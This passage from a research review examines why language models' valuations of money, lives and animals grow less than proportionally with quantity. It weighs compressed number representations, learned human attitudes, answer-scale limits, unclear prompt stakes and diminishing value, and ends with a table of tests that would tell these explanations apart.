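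More linear ratings did not always come with better choices. When Kimi could see its history, it took 73.9% of the favourable money gambles, down from 94.3%, and 26.1% of the unfavourable ones, up from 10.0%. The history included its earlier choices, which may have led it to repeat a pattern. In the stock study, Marks and Vollberg left choices out of the history, and Kimi took 91.7% of the favourable gambles and 3.7% of the unfavourable ones.

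### An early test with GPT-3.5

An informal test of GPT-3.5 Turbo had already found a similar effect of context. In each chat, the model had to say what percentage of revenue a company should spend to solve a problem that made each affected employee miss one day of work a week. The share of the workforce affected varied between chats, and the suggested spending stopped rising once that share passed 25%. The suggested spending was also almost the same when the problem left affected employees unable to work at all.

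When the tester asked all the questions in the same chat, spending rose with the share of employees affected. But the tester started with the smallest share and worked upwards, so the model could easily have raised each answer a little without judging how large the problem was. This was also a quick test of one old model. Still, a logarithmic code alone would not produce the plateau.

### What the straight lines rule out

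The joint ratings show that the models had usable information about size. This rules out the explanation that they read £0.20 and £12 too imprecisely to rate them in proportion, and agrees with the earlier calculation that noise would have to be implausibly large. It also rules out a readout that always takes ratings directly from a logarithmic position.

Results from side-by-side valuation do not show that isolated ratings are unaffected by the compressed scale. A model may rely on approximate size when it values a sum alone, and calculate when it has something to compare the sum with. The two methods could use different information from the same hidden states.

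GPT-5 nano's joint ratings suggest such a switch. In 25 of the 30 runs with money, it returned the sums as ratings, rounded to whole numbers, so that winning £12 got +12 and losing £12 got −12. It did the same in 13 of the 30 runs with stocks. These ratings are sensible, but the model could copy the digits without representing how large £12 is, using only the digit codes that Levy and Geva found. An exponent of 0.98 obtained this way is therefore weak evidence about the magnitude scale.

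Kimi appears to have done something different. Its fitted curve for wins gives £12 a rating of almost exactly 50, the top of the scale. The simplest rule with this result is

rating = 50 × sum / largest sum

which gives £6 a rating of 25 and £3 a rating of 12.5. Marks and Vollberg point to a theory from 1965 by the psychologist Allen Parducci, in which people judge each item by its place among the others and spread their answers over the available range.

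In single evaluation, Kimi could not apply this rule because the prompts did not state that the largest sum was £12. A scale from −50 to +50 that covered every possible win, including millions of pounds, would have to be compressed or place both £0.20 and £12 close to zero. Kimi may therefore have given flat ratings because it had no point of comparison, not because it failed to read the number. Hsee's experiments on people support this explanation. People surely prefer more ice cream to less, but their valuations of ice cream and dictionaries were sensitive to quantity only when they compared options, not when they judged each one alone.

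Marks and Vollberg did not test a wider or unlimited scale, and the choice of scale can matter. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing only the range of a rating scale moved 18.2% of model-scored texts into a different category. A direct check would keep single evaluation but state that a £12 win deserves a rating of 50. If the exponents then rose close to 1, the missing comparison would explain most of the flatness.

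Models can still respond strongly to some numbers in single evaluation. Alexander and Kling varied household income between separate prompts about cleaner water. For Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, willingness to pay rose at least in proportion to income between $35,000 and $75,000, with elasticities of 1.0 to 2.2, but it hardly rose with the area of water. The researchers suggest that a model could pass their tests by advising a fixed share of income, reduced for distant water. Such a rule would make offers proportional to income and independent of area, whatever scale the model uses for numbers.

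Large payoffs can even matter more when a model values options separately than when it chooses between them. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models chose a sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job over one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job, but put a higher price on the $1,400 lead in a separate session. The weight a model gives a number therefore depends on the type of question as well as on whether other options are present.

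### Whether context changes the number code

Alternatively, other quantities in the prompt may change how the model represents each number. Log compression could then make ratings flat when quantities are rated separately, but disappear when they are rated together.

This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Later sums in a list cannot change the hidden states for the first one, yet in the 25 runs where GPT-5 nano copied the sums, it rated every outcome at face value, including the first.

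This argument has two gaps. First, the instructions before the list also differed between conditions, and they included three example ratings (20, −15 and 8), which could have affected the first sum's hidden states. Second, GPT-5 nano can reason in writing before it answers. If it wrote the first sum out again after reading the list, the new copy's hidden states could reflect all the other sums.

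Direct evidence about the effect of context covers only small numbers. Hu and colleagues compared sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples" with sentences that mention another number first, such as "A number bigger than two is three". They rotated and rescaled the layouts of the numbers 1 to 9 from different tasks to match them as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

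This suggests that the compression remains when one other number is present. But the study did not compare the same sentence with and without other quantities, and 1 to 9 is a narrow range. Rotation also hides changes of direction that could matter if a later layer reads size along one fixed direction. That layer would receive different values if the layout rotated, even if the distances between numbers stayed the same.

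Context can change representations in other ways. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that the layout of Gemma 2's hidden states depends on the kind of task in the prompt, although it did not study number size. Marjieh and colleagues note that a model may need to treat digits such as 911 as a number in one context and as a string in another. A long list of sums could lead a model to treat digits more as numbers without changing how those numbers are spaced on its internal scale.

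Context can also affect how a model values quantities after it has read the numbers, without changing how it encodes them. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used a bandit task, in which a model repeatedly chooses between options and learns from their payoffs. The models' choices depended on how an option had compared with its neighbours as well as on its payoffs.

An experiment on an open model could separate these possibilities. Researchers would measure the spacing between the model's representations of different sums in single and joint prompts, and check whether it changes along with the ratings. If the ratings became more linear while the spacing stayed logarithmic, the change would have to come from the readout or from other information, such as the digits.

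### Lives and animals

Ratings of a £12 prize are a poor guide to how models value saving lives. Models are trained on many texts that add, divide and compare sums of money, and a rating of one's own happiness need not rise in proportion to a prize. No study seems to have repeated all three conditions with numbers of lives or animals.

Raiyan ran the closest experiment with victims, comparing donations to a named child with donations to a fund for millions of people. When the 16 models saw the causes separately, they gave an average of $2.94 to the child and $2.78 to the fund. When they had to divide $5 between the two, they gave $2.47 to the child and $1.28 to the fund, and kept the rest.

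Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation weakens the preference for the child, because the average donation in the joint condition, $2.85, was close to what the child received alone. But the way the models divided the budget suggests the opposite, since the gap between the causes grew from $0.16 to $1.19. The models did not give in proportion to the number of victims even when the child and the millions were presented together. Proportional giving would have made little sense, because $5 buys about the same amount of help however many people are in need. This experiment also did not vary the number of victims, and Raiyan's experiment that did had no joint condition.

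Forced choices put two quantities of lives or animals in one prompt, and the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues estimated from them remained roughly logarithmic. Comparison makes ratings of money more linear, but this result could mean that it doesn't do the same for valuations of lives. However, if a model always saves the larger group, we can tell only that it ranks that group higher, not how many times more it values it.

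A repeat of the money experiment would have to ask for amounts rather than ratings. For example, one prompt could list 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds and request an offer for each. The scale from −50 to +50 would be too coarse for the range in Raiyan's victim-count experiment. If saving 3,000,000 people were rated 50, a proportional rating for saving fewer than 30,000 would round to zero.

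## Other explanations for flat valuations

A fixed number code can't explain why a model's ratings of money become more linear when it sees several sums together, so something else must cause at least part of the flattening. Models may have learned flat valuations from people, run out of room on the answer scale, or misunderstood what was at stake. In some cases they may be right that a good's value grows less than proportionally with its quantity.

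### Valuations learned from human writing

Models learn from what people write, and people don't express a hundred times as much grief about 1,000 deaths as about 10. A model that had learned this pattern could give flat valuations even if its internal number scale were linear.

Olivola and Sagara proposed in 2009 that human reactions to deaths depend on the death tolls people have come across. As Moat, Olivola and colleagues (2016), in *Searching Choices*, describe the theory, people compare a new toll with others they remember, and their shock depends on its rank:

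shock(N) = share of remembered tolls that are N or smaller

Olivola and Sagara estimated how often people encounter different death tolls by counting news headlines containing phrases such as "10 people died". They also asked people to recall deadly events and estimate how many had died in each. In both cases, small tolls far outnumbered large ones, and frequency fell roughly as a power of the toll.

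Suppose that death tolls run up to a million and that a toll of n is 1/n as common as a toll of one. Ten deaths then rank at or above 20% of remembered events, 1,000 deaths above 52% and 100,000 deaths above 84%. If shock is proportional to rank, 100,000 deaths are only about four times as shocking as ten, which gives a magnitude exponent of 0.15. If frequency fell as 1/n² instead, ten deaths would rank at or above 94% of events, and the curve would be almost flat beyond that, unlike a logarithmic one.

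Two further studies support the theory. In an experiment, changing which death tolls people saw changed how willing they were to take risks with lives. According to Olivola's article in the British Academy Review (2010), sensitivity also fell off more sharply in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. These countries differ in many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence than the comparison between countries.

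Valuations also depend on what the number counts. According to *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, donations after natural disasters depend on how many people died but not on how many survivors need help. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) scanned 25 people while they read about lives in danger or lottery credits they might lose. Brain responses rose with the number of credits and fell with the number of British lives. Both quantities covered the same five size ranges, so a shared number code can't by itself explain the opposite trends.

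Language models copy human preferences, sometimes without good reason. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two invented currencies of equal value. The models favoured the first currency after reading that people preferred 12 units of it to 11 of the other, although the larger amount explains that preference. They also showed more loss aversion after reading research that reported more of it, even though the text described it as a bias. Because the human behaviour was described in the prompt, these experiments show that models copy readily, but not that they learned flat valuations from their training text.

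Models trained only to predict text are more informative. In Raiyan's study, the base version of Llama 3 70B gave $3.11 to a named child and $2.25 to millions of people, a gap of $0.86. The version trained to follow instructions gave $5.00 and $4.01, a gap of $0.99. Raiyan concludes that the later training amplified the preference, because the standardised effect rose from 0.47 to 1.38. But the gap in dollars hardly changed, so most of that rise reflects more uniform answers. The preference for the child therefore seems to come largely from ordinary text.

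This explanation also covers falling donations, since people themselves may give less as the number of victims grows. The full title of *Compassion Fade* states that emotional response and charity are greatest for a single child in need.

However, models do not match people exactly. The money ratings in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* had exponents of 0.37 or less, while the standard human estimate, from choices, is about 0.88. People doing the same task also rated wins and equal losses about equally, but most of the models did not. Models may have learned from how people write about outcomes rather than how they choose, but nobody has measured whether the valuations in that writing are flat enough to explain the models' ratings.

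### A common cause in the training text

Wu and colleagues derived an efficient number code in which a number's position is the share of all numbers in the text that are no larger. Olivola and Sagara's formula for shock has the same form, except that it counts only death tolls. Small values dominate both sets of numbers, so the same text could compress a model's number scale and flatten its valuations without either effect causing the other.

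A correlation across models between more compressed number scales and flatter valuations of lives would therefore prove little. Training text with few large numbers would probably also contain few large death tolls, so both explanations would predict the correlation. Awad and colleagues' comparison of models trained on different text collections would have this problem if someone extended it to valuations.

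Researchers could change the training text to test whether the flatness comes from the number code or from valuations learned from reports of deaths. They could add large numbers to inventories and population tables while leaving reports of deaths alone. If the number code causes the flatness, the model's valuations of lives should become steeper. They could also add large tolls to reports of deaths and remove equally large numbers from other text, which would leave overall number frequencies unchanged. This should change the valuations only if the model learned them from those reports.

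### Limits and habits in the answer

A model could value lives in proportion to their number and still give flat answers because the answer scale is too narrow. The models Raiyan tested could donate at most $5, so a model that gave $1 to one victim and $5 to three million would have a magnitude exponent of only 0.11. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B gave $5 on every trial when Raiyan compared one child with millions, so they could not give more for the larger group.

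Giving the same amount for one victim or a million may be reasonable here, because the appeals in this experiment vary how many people need help but not how many the money will help. The "total scale neglect" that Raiyan reports for Granite and Qwen3-235B is therefore not necessarily a mistake. In the bird survey, by contrast, the larger programme would have saved more birds.

This distinction also means that a compressed scale could produce falling donations. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people value lifesaving less when more lives are at risk. *Pseudoinefficacy* describes a study in which people preferred a programme that saved two lives out of four over one that saved two out of 1,700. On a natural logarithmic scale, reducing the number of victims from 10 to 9 is a step of 0.105, while reducing it from 1,000 to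 999 is a step of 0.001. Compression can therefore make the same help worth less when there are more victims, but the predicted drop is far too steep. Help would lose about 99% of its value as the number of victims rose from 10 to 1,000, whereas donations fell by only 28% between one victim and three million.

Models also favour certain numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), models reported their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and 89% to 97% of the answers were multiples of 5. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, the share was still 71% to 83%. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored answers on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and 58.5% of the scores were exactly 7.0. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews other research which found that models used as raters avoid the ends of the scale. These habits can hide a real response to quantity, but none of these studies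 varied a quantity of lives or goods, so they don't show how much of the flatness the habits cause.

Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that their scale from −50 to +50 could mimic diminishing sensitivity. They counter that the curve appeared with both money and stocks, but this doesn't help much because both tasks used the same scale. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of losses are better evidence against this explanation. It rated wins of £6 to £12 at the very top of the scale, so the limit may well have flattened that curve. But its ratings for losses of the same size averaged only about −25, which left half of the negative side unused, and the exponent for losses was still just 0.35.

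A cap doesn't fully explain the pattern in people either. In a separate task, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler asked their participants to allocate up to £100,000 to each of 12 flood projects. The published averages per life imply these allocations for British lives:

| British lives saved | Average allocation |
|---|---|
| 1 | £13,200 |
| 5 | £14,900 |
| 32 | £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £76,100 |

The overall exponent is about 0.19. The cap on answers can't have caused the flatness for small numbers of lives, because only two or three of the 25 participants gave the maximum for 1, 5 or 32 lives. Forced choices don't use a capped answer scale, and the utilities derived from them are still roughly logarithmic.

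If the answer format matters, raising the maximum donation from $5 to $5,000 should make donations rise more steeply with the number of victims, even when the numbers of victims tested stay the same. The higher maximum should not have this effect if the flatness comes only from compressed number representations.

### Unclear stakes

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as 600 Christians or 500 Muslims recovering from a terminal illness, without stating in the prompt that the group not chosen would die. A model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one.

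A critic who reran the team's code raised this objection online. With the original wording, GPT-4o valued one atheist life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. When the critic rewrote each option to state who would survive and who would die, that exchange rate fell to 1.4, and the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7.

The critic argued that a model could prefer news of a Nigerian's recovery from malaria to news of an American's without valuing American lives any less. Both recoveries are good news, but the American's also suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States.

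Mantas Mazeika, the first author, replied that the team had deliberately asked about changes from a baseline, not about mutually exclusive outcomes. Mazeika argued that spelling out the deaths describes a different situation, so the utilities should differ too. Terminal illness exists everywhere, Mazeika added, so mentioning it gives little new information, and adding "who would otherwise die" to the prompt had hardly changed the results. Mazeika also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

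The critic replied that the published result seemed to come from the prompt without "who would otherwise die", and asked why the rewrite changed the result so much if the original was already clear. The exchange ended without agreement. The objection seems right when applied to the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because in a real trade the other group dies.

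It is less clear what the rewrite did to scope sensitivity. If both groups have the same slope a, the exchange-rate formula for logarithmic utilities reduces to

rate = e^(gap / a)

where the gap is the difference in utility between saving one member of each group. The gap divided by a is 1.77 for a rate of 5.9 and 0.34 for a rate of 1.4. Either the gap between the groups shrank to about a fifth, or the model became about five times as sensitive to the number of lives, or both changed. The critic reported the rates but not the slopes. If the slope did rise, unclear stakes had been flattening the valuations.

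Unclear stakes don't explain some of the other results well. Alexander and Kling's prompts stated the policy and its annual tax, and the models' valuations were still only slightly higher for a much larger area. The test of the reframing was also informal. It used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the critic found that GPT-4o mini's answer probabilities varied between identical requests. A proper test would state the cost of each option and measure the slope for one good at a time.

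### Diminishing value as a judgment

Some valuations should rise less than proportionally with quantity. People tend to spend money on their most urgent needs first, so a second million pounds usually helps them less than the first.

This defence applies only to sums that are large compared with a person's wealth. If someone with £10,000 values wealth by its logarithm, winning £12 is worth 59.96 times as much as winning £0.20, almost exactly the 60 to 1 ratio of the sums. Diminishing value therefore can't justify the very flat ratings of small prizes. But people were rating their happiness, and much of the pleasure of a small prize may come from winning at all.

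The defence can also apply to habitats, clean water and wildlife. Someone who cares only about whether a bird species survives can reasonably value all three programmes in the bird survey about equally, because even the largest concerned only about 2% of the population, but this reasoning doesn't apply if they care about the suffering of each bird.

The main argument for valuing human lives in proportion to their number is that each person loses just as much by dying no matter how many others die. *Compassion Fade* describes valuing every life equally as the standard of egalitarian theories, and *Pseudoinefficacy* holds that the scale of a disaster should be the main reason to act.

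Logarithmic value also leads to choices that are hard to defend. Suppose that saving N lives is worth ln(N + 1). Saving 1,000 people in one rescue is worth 6.9, but saving the same people one at a time is worth 693 in total. This rule also favours saving 10 people for certain (2.40) over a 50% chance of saving 100 (2.31), even though the gamble would save five times as many people on average.

Some philosophers deny that losses to different people add up to a larger loss, because nobody experiences the total. That view could justify ignoring the number of people affected, but it gives no reason for a logarithmic curve. A more practical argument is that a household can't pay in proportion to the number of lives at stake, because it would soon run out of money. This is a good defence of flat willingness to pay, but it doesn't justify flat valuations when a model advises a government or charity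 on which programme saves more people.

Marks and Vollberg raise a related problem about money. A model that maximises expected winnings may give advice that a cautious user dislikes, but matching the user's feelings may reduce expected winnings. Following the user's attitude to money is reasonable for personal finances. It is harder to justify valuing strangers' lives according to a user's concern, which declines with each additional life.

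Even where diminishing value is defensible, a model may give flat answers for other reasons. A considered view should stay stable when the prompt changes, but the money ratings did not, and neither did donations. When Raiyan asked models to reason step by step, they gave $3.26 to an identified victim and $2.84 to victims described by statistics. When the instructions focused on lives saved per dollar, the amounts were $3.15 and $3.23. This experiment didn't vary the number of victims, but it suggests that the models' answers didn't reflect a settled view about how to weigh one person against many.

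### Tests that separate the explanations

These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may apply to different tasks. The table shows how each test should affect the valuation curve if only one explanation were true:

| Test | Number code | Learned valuations | Answer format | Unclear stakes | Diminishing value | Tested in models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the same quantities in another notation | Changes if the model reads them less precisely | Same | Same | Same | Same | No |
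| Use the same numbers for a different good | Similar | Different | Same | May differ | Different if the good has different uses | Not cleanly; in people, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler found opposite brain responses |
| Show several quantities together | Stays curved | May straighten | May straighten | May straighten | Stays curved | Yes for money, where Marks and Vollberg found nearly straight lines; no for lives |
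| Raise the maximum answer | Same | Same | Steeper | Same | Same | No |
| State what each choice costs | Same | Same | Same | Steeper | Same | Only for exchange rates between groups |
| Change death tolls in the training text but not overall number frequencies | Same | Changes | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Move hidden states along the magnitude direction | Changes as if the number had changed | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No |
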